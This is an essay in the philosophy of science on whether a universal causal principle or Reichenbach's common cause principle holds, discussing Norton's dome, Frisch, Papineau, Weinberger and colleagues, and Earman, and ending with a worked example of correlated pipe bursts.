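If the principle that everything has a cause restricts what the world can be like, somebody should be able to state the restriction, but no proposed version has lasted. Aristotle explained motion partly by final causes, the goals that things move towards, but physicists dropped these in the seventeenth century. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another through empty space, but by the nineteenth century physicists had reluctantly accepted that gravity does. Causation then came to mean only determinism, until quantum theory emerged. Philosophers now often require only that causes change the probabilities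 of their effects, and Norton thinks that this fails too.

If fundamentalism restricts nothing, any science counts as causal, however strange it is. Calling it causal then gives no information about the world.

Reichenbach's principle fits the dilemma well. If it requires only that his four conditions be met, it rules nothing out, because one can always add a suitable event to the probability space. The principle gains content when critics require a single, suitably located common cause for several correlations, but Bell's theorem then counts against it.

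Norton argues that restricting the principle to well-behaved parts of science won't save it, because nobody knows where to draw the line. Most people would draw it between quantum and classical physics, but he thinks that classical physics also allows uncaused events. And if each science may have its own causal principle, someone with a little imagination can find one to fit any science.

### The mass on the dome

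Norton's example of an uncaused event in classical physics is a small mass at rest on top of a frictionless dome. Let r be the mass's distance from the top, measured along the surface, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The dome's surface lies (2/3g)r^(3/2) below the top, and with a suitable choice of units, Newton's second law gives

d²r/dt² = √r.

One solution is that r stays at 0 for ever. But for any time T there is another:

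r = 0 up to time T, and r = (t − T)⁴/144 afterwards.

Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which equals the square root of r, so the equation holds. If we measure in metres and seconds, the mass is 7 millimetres from the top one second after T and 11 centimetres away after two seconds. Nothing about the dome or its surroundings changes at T, and nothing favours the direction in which the mass sets off.

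This doesn't break Newton's first law, although it seems to. At T the mass is still at the top, where no force acts on it, and its acceleration is zero. T is the last moment at which the mass is at rest. There is no first moment of motion at which a cause could set it moving.

The mass's spontaneous motion is less mysterious in reverse. Someone could slide the mass up from the rim at exactly the right speed for it to stop at the top and stay there. Newton's laws allow the reverse of any such motion, so the mass can also rest at the top and then slide down spontaneously. On a hemispherical dome, the mass would take infinitely long to reach the top, so it could not start moving spontaneously.

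The theory also gives no probabilities for T. There are infinitely many seconds, so if all were equally likely, each would have probability zero and the mass would never move. A rule like the one for radioactive decay would need an average waiting time, which nothing in the set-up fixes. In a later paper, Norton uses "probabilism" for the belief that probabilities can represent every kind of uncertainty, and considers it as much a dogma as determinism was. He also mentions inflationary cosmology, which gives no unique probabilities for the universes it allows.

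This limits Reichenbach's principle too. If the masses on two such domes, far apart, started moving at the same instant, we would find it as surprising as two geysers spouting together. But if there are no probabilities, there is no correlation, and the principle doesn't apply.

No real dome behaves like this, however, because the curvature at the top would have to be infinite and real surfaces consist of atoms. The example shows that Newtonian mechanics does not guarantee that every event has a cause, but it does not describe an actual event without one. Someone who holds the general causal principle as a contingent truth therefore loses an argument for it but does not face a counterexample.

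### Causes as a folk science

Norton compares causes to caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat. There is no such fluid, but heat flowing along a metal bar behaves like one as long as none of it turns into work or another form of energy. Similarly, parts of the world behave as if some principle of causality governed them, so Norton does not regard causes as fictions. He calls the approximate causal descriptions of these parts "folk sciences" of causation.

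Norton first treated causal labels as empty wherever they added no facts, but he later allowed that they can be useful. Ohm's law relates the voltage across a wire to the current and the resistance. The law is easier to understand if we call the voltage the cause that pushes the current through, though this adds nothing to its content. Labels are most useful when they mark a real distinction. For example, if high blood pressure is called a cause of strokes, a doctor can infer that lowering it will prevent some strokes.

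Norton also rejects the defence that the principle of causality is a rule. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had called it a "maxim for inquiry" that directs scientists to analyse processes independently of the particular time and place. Norton answers that such a maxim may help scientists find things because of some fact about the world, in which case the first half of the dilemma applies. Otherwise its usefulness depends only on human psychology and methods. Popper's rule faces the same choice. But a search can be worthwhile because of a fact that isn't universal, so the failure of universal principles doesn't settle whether the rule is a good one.

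### Does physics use a causal principle?

Frisch (2008), in *Causal Reasoning in Physics*, replied that a causal condition plays an important part in deriving at least one physical law. His example concerns the scattering of light in a material such as glass. Norton (2009), in *Is There an Independent Principle of Causality in Physics?*, sets out the calculation before disputing what it shows. Incoming light makes the charges in the glass oscillate, and the oscillating charges emit light of their own. At each point, the scattered field at time t is

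scattered(t) = ∫ G(s) × incident(t − s) ds,

where the integral runs over all values of s, positive and negative. G(s) is the weight given to light that arrived s seconds earlier. A negative s refers to light that has not arrived yet, so physicists set G(s) to zero for every negative s. With this condition they derive the dispersion relations, which connect how strongly a material absorbs light of different frequencies with how much it bends them.

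The equations of classical electrodynamics hold equally well with time reversed, so they don't seem to supply this condition. Frisch treats it as an additional principle that effects never precede their causes, though he accepts that it may not hold everywhere.

Norton answers that physicists have chosen which cases to study. They start with charges at rest and a wave approaching, so the charges stay at rest until the wave arrives, like a buoy in calm water before the ripples reach it. For simple materials, physicists can calculate G and show that it is zero for negative s. For others, the calculation is too complicated, and physicists appeal to causality in textbooks instead.

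He adds that a principle with exceptions is useful only if we can tell where it applies. The principle adds nothing if we have to work that out from what we already know about the glass. To show how hard it is to find a general test, he imagines a universe that contains only a scattering process and its exact reverse. In the reverse process, waves converge on oscillating charges and leave them at rest. Every property of one process has a counterpart in the other. If the principle holds for the first process, it fails for the second, but no physical difference explains why we should apply it to the first.

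Frisch doubts that anyone could rigorously derive dispersion theory from the behaviour of the individual charges. If he is right, physicists are doing more than avoiding a long calculation. But even if Norton is right, the question remains why the starting conditions physicists choose nearly always suit real materials. In the reverse process, waves from every direction would have to arrive in step with the charges. Norton agrees with Einstein that this is possible but very unlikely.

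However, it is unlikely only if waves from different directions are independent of each other and of the charges when nothing has connected them. This assumption is the qualitative part of Reichenbach's principle, applied to influences that have not yet met. The scattering case therefore supports the common cause principle better than it supports a ban on effects that precede their causes. Here the principle is an assumption about how processes begin, so Norton could accept it as one more physical fact and still deny that it comes from a general theory of causation.

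### Causation as a pattern of correlations

Another way to defend the common cause principle is to make it part of what causation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reichenbach himself built the principle into a probabilistic theory of causation. I. J. Good and Patrick Suppes developed such theories in the 1960s and 1970s. Roughly, they held that an earlier event causes a later one if the two are positively correlated and nothing still earlier screens off the correlation. Later versions do without the order in time. Papineau gives one on which A causes B if and only if

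- A is correlated with B,
- everything correlated with A is correlated with B, and
- something correlated with B is not correlated with A.

In his example of anxiety, weight and high blood pressure, weight is correlated with blood pressure but not with anxiety. So on this definition, anxiety can cause high blood pressure, but not the other way around.

A definition of this kind can have no exceptions. Smoke is a good sign of fire even though some smoke has another source, but nobody could define fire as whatever produces smoke. Likewise, a researcher can rely on the common cause principle if it usually holds, but someone who identifies causes with patterns of correlation needs it to hold in every possible case. If the sea level in Venice and the price of bread are correlated, that person must conclude either that the two are causally linked or that something is wrong with the correlation.

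Defenders of the common cause principle usually exclude correlations that come from trends, selection effects and entangled particles. They must explain what is wrong with these correlations without mentioning causes, since they want to define causes in terms of the correlations that remain. Papineau, who once held a theory of this kind, thinks they might succeed. For instance, researchers may be able to detect a selection effect by adding the common effect to their data.

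He considers failures of faithfulness more damaging because they involve ordinary causes and ordinary correlations. A researcher who concludes from Hesslow's figures for the pill that thrombosis causes pregnancy has made an unlucky mistake, but the conclusion would be true if causation were only the pattern of correlations.

### Causation as a structure of laws

Papineau now looks for causation in the laws behind the correlations. In the simplest case, his example has three equations:

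weight = e₁
anxiety = e₂
blood pressure = a × weight + b × anxiety + e₃

The error terms e₁, e₂ and e₃ contain enough detail to make the equations deterministic, and they are independent of one another. We could rearrange the equations to start with blood pressure:

blood pressure = f₁, where f₁ = a × e₁ + b × e₂ + e₃
weight = blood pressure / a + f₂, where f₂ = −(b × e₂ + e₃)/a

These fit the same facts, but the error terms f₁ and f₂ are correlated because both contain e₂ and e₃. Requiring independent error terms therefore selects the first order, in which weight and anxiety influence blood pressure. In general, X causes Y if X comes before Y in a chain of such laws. Reichenbach's principle then follows from the theorem about independent error terms, for any quantities the laws cover.

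Papineau expects these structures to be common, because physicists also use deterministic equations and independent microscopic starting conditions to explain the spread of heat and similar processes. He concludes that causation depends on large-scale features of the world. He therefore has to say that a world containing only two hard particles, one of which knocks the other into motion, is impossible, although some philosophers think they can imagine one.

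His treatment of the exceptions also follows from the theory:

- *Trends.* The correlation between sea levels and bread prices is between two features of the same year. The laws behind it connect each year's sea level with the previous year's, and likewise for bread, so they are not laws relating features of a single year.
- *Selection.* If researchers study only people with high blood pressure, the error terms for anxiety and weight are no longer independent among the people they study.
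- *Entanglement.* The measurement results are not determined, so no deterministic laws cover them.

If quantum chance is real, undetermined results could be correlated even when all their causes were independent. Papineau replies that this happens only in carefully controlled experiments, so the last exception does not apply everywhere. Outside the laboratory, entangled particles soon interact with other objects, and the results of these interactions are generally independent. The laws are then "pseudo-deterministic", meaning that they produce the same correlations as deterministic laws would.

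Chance also makes little difference to what people should do. Suppose that anxiety raises the probability of high blood pressure by 20 percentage points, never prevents it, and is independent of the other causes of high blood pressure. If the world is deterministic, anxiety determines whether one person in five gets high blood pressure, while if it isn't, anxiety raises a person's chance of getting it by 20 points on average. Somebody who doesn't know their own circumstances has the same reason to seek treatment either way.

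### Explained or defined away?

A restriction on the principle explains an exception if it identifies what goes wrong. If "the laws don't cover this" means only "the principle fails here", the restriction just defines the exception away. Papineau's account of selection does explain the exceptions, because it predicts that the principle will fail when researchers choose people by a common effect, and anyone can check how a clinic chose its patients.

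But the account needs more than equations with independent error terms, because we can write such equations for nearly any data. In the clinic that treats only people with high blood pressure, 64% of anxious patients and 71% of calm ones are overweight. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1, independent of anxiety, and let a patient be overweight if U is below 0.64 for the anxious or 0.71 for the calm. This equation fits the clinic's records perfectly and would make calmness a cause of excess weight. Papineau answers that contrived equations like this are not real laws, or do not fit into a larger system that covers more quantities. That seems right here, since the equation fails once we add people with normal blood pressure. But his answer also means that we can't tell from a correlation alone whether the principle covers it.

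Papineau's explanation of trends is less convincing. Causes often take time to act. The Australian interest rate responded to how far it had been from the American rate in the previous quarter, and economists reasonably treat this as causal. If laws that link one quarter to the next count in that case, they should also count for sea levels and bread prices. Papineau could treat each quarter's rate as a separate variable, but then each year's sea level and bread price would also be separate variables, which would allow Hoover's reply that there is no correlation for the principle to explain.

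Entanglement is an intermediate case. The mathematics depends on determinism, which is why the principle can fail without it. But most undetermined events, such as a radioactive decay that sets off two detectors, are consistent with the principle. If "pseudo-deterministic" only meant that the correlations obey the principle, the restriction would be circular. To avoid this, Papineau needs the physical claim that interactions with the surroundings destroy the unusual correlations.

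### Conditions that causal reasoning exploits

Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, start from physical claims of this kind. They compare causal reasoning to vision. The human visual system judges shapes from shading by assuming that light comes from above and that objects tend to bulge outwards. These assumptions hold often enough to make the system useful, though they are not true by definition. People likewise developed ways of reasoning about causes that suit the world they live in.

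According to Weinberger and colleagues, Reichenbach's principle links correlations to what happens when somebody intervenes, and the two could in theory be unconnected. We can perhaps imagine a world full of correlated pairs in which changing one member never changes the other and no third thing changes both. Our world isn't like that, so they treat the principle as contingent and call the causal Markov condition "at least a candidate general truth".

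The principle would be of little use if everything were correlated with everything else, because researchers could not tell which variables caused which. They depend on finding variables that are independent of each other, such as the results of coin tosses and the way genes for different traits pass to offspring.

Other kinds of independence help too. Heating one of two connected springs changes its stiffness but not the other's, so an engineer can study them separately. If we sample more mountain towns, the typical temperature at each altitude stays the same, but the typical altitude at each temperature changes. This difference suggests that altitude affects temperature and not the other way round. Some programs use differences like this to infer the direction of causation from data on just two variables, and they do much better than chance.

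Weinberger and colleagues then ask why there is so much independence. One reason is that forces weaken with distance. Beyond the scale of an atom, only electromagnetism and gravity matter, but large objects are usually electrically neutral, and the Earth's gravity is much stronger than that of everything else nearby. For example, when two planets orbit a heavy star, the star's pull is the main influence on both. If the planets are far apart, the smaller influences on each are independent, so a model of their motion has independent error terms.

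Interactions with the surroundings also remove correlations. Two gas molecules have correlated momenta just after they collide, but later collisions with other molecules soon make the momenta practically independent. Similarly, the results of measurements on entangled particles become independent after the particles interact with their environment. These examples support the physical claim that Papineau's argument requires.

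Whether two things are independent also depends on how precisely we describe them. The exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup may depend very slightly on where its owner is sitting, because of gravity, but this dependence disappears if we measure the positions to only ten digits. For most purposes, it is enough that things are independent at the scale that interests us.

These considerations explain why separate things tend not to become correlated, but not why they were uncorrelated to begin with. The pairs of lamps that have always flashed in step exert no force on each other but remain correlated. Later collisions remove a correlation between two molecules only if the molecules they meet are not correlated in some compensating way. Weinberger and colleagues cite Boltzmann's assumption that molecules are independent before they collide as an example of useful independence. This is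 the same assumption about initial conditions that Price and the scattering case brought out, and the weakening of forces with distance does not replace it.

They accept that causal reasoning may not work everywhere. In general relativity, for example, physicists need the geometry of space and time to describe how matter and energy are distributed, so it is unclear what it would mean to change only the matter and see how the geometry responds. Some gene networks may also rearrange themselves so thoroughly when a biologist disables one gene that they have no stable causal structure to discover.

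Norton could object that this is another principle that holds except when it doesn't. But researchers can often check the conditions before they know the answer they are looking for. In a randomised trial, they can establish that a coin toss is independent of the patients' health before they know whether the drug works. If they then conclude that the drug works, they have learned something new, not just put a label on something they already knew.

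The two sides are close on other points. Like Norton, Weinberger and colleagues reject attempts to work out what causation must be like from concepts alone. Norton, in turn, thinks the most useful labels come from Woodward's account, which treats causes as things we could use to change their effects. Weinberger and colleagues disagree more with Papineau, because they doubt that anyone can reduce causation to facts about statistical independence.

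### When everything is correlated

Whichever reading is right, we need to be able to tell when a case conflicts with the principle. Earman thinks the vagueness of Reichenbach's conditions makes this difficult, and the main counterexamples support his view. Philosophers disagree about whether the weights of a brick's two halves are distinct facts, whether the description of Cartwright's factory is complete, and what the probabilities of high sea levels and expensive bread refer to. The four conditions don't settle any of these questions.

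Earman also argues that Reichenbach neglected other explanations of statistical dependence and did not consider cases where dependence is so widespread that its ubiquity is the main thing to explain. For example, quantum field theory predicts that even in empty space, regions at any distance from each other are correlated, though the correlations weaken with distance. Looking for a separate common cause for each pair of regions would be endless, so it seems better to ask why the vacuum has this structure at all. The answer might still involve causes, but the principle does not lead anyone to ask this question, because it deals with correlations one pair at a time.

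This is almost the opposite of the situation Weinberger and colleagues describe, in which most things are independent and a correlation stands out. The two can be partly reconciled, because correlations that are everywhere at the finest level may be too small to notice at the scale of planets and people. But then Reichenbach's idea that correlation is the exception, and so needs a cause, depends on the level of description.

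### An unexplained correlation

Suppose water pipes in two towns burst in the same weeks more often than expected by chance. The towns have separate networks, and the water company's model doesn't explain the correlation. The table shows, for each position, what would count against it and what an engineer who held it would do next.

| Position | What would count against it | What the engineer should do |
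|---|---|---|
| Norton: no universal causal principle is factual | A causal principle that restricts every science and survives new discoveries | Study pipes, soil and weather, without assuming that a common cause must exist |
| Probabilistic theories: causation is a pattern of correlations | One possible case in which the pattern and the causes differ | Add variables until something screens off the correlation, unless it is of an excluded kind |
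| Papineau: causation consists in laws with independent error terms | Causation without such laws, or such laws without causation | Rule out trends and selection, then look for a link |
| Weinberger and colleagues: the principle is contingent, and its use depends on conditions in the world | Widespread correlations with no matching effects of interventions | Check that local influences are independent, and change something in one town |
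| Earman: the principle is too vague as it stands | A clear version that settles the disputed cases | Consider other explanations, and find out whether pipes in every town burst together |
| Popper's rule: never stop looking for explanations | No observation, though the search may be a waste of time | Keep looking |

Van Fraassen's maxim and Reiss's fallible rule about evidence would also suit the engineer, since both allow the search to stop.

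Under any of these positions, the engineer would probably start by checking the weather, the supplier of the pipes and the way the company records repairs. If cold weeks turned out to affect both towns, that would be consistent with all the positions.

The differences matter if years of careful work reveal no cause. Someone who identifies causation with patterns of correlation must insist that there is a hidden cause or show that this correlation does not count. Papineau could say that there is a hidden cause or that no suitable laws cover the bursts. Weinberger and colleagues could conclude that the pipes are one of the systems that resist causal analysis at this level of description. Norton would not find the failure surprising.

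If people invoke a restriction only after a search has failed, no evidence can count against the principle. The company should therefore establish beforehand, as far as it can, whether the conditions hold. It can check that its records are not a biased selection, remove any trends and seasonal patterns, and test whether bursts in other, unconnected towns are independent. If the conditions seem to hold and the correlation remains, the company has good reason to keep looking. If the search still fails, that is some evidence against the principle, because nobody can blame the failure on conditions the company has already checked.
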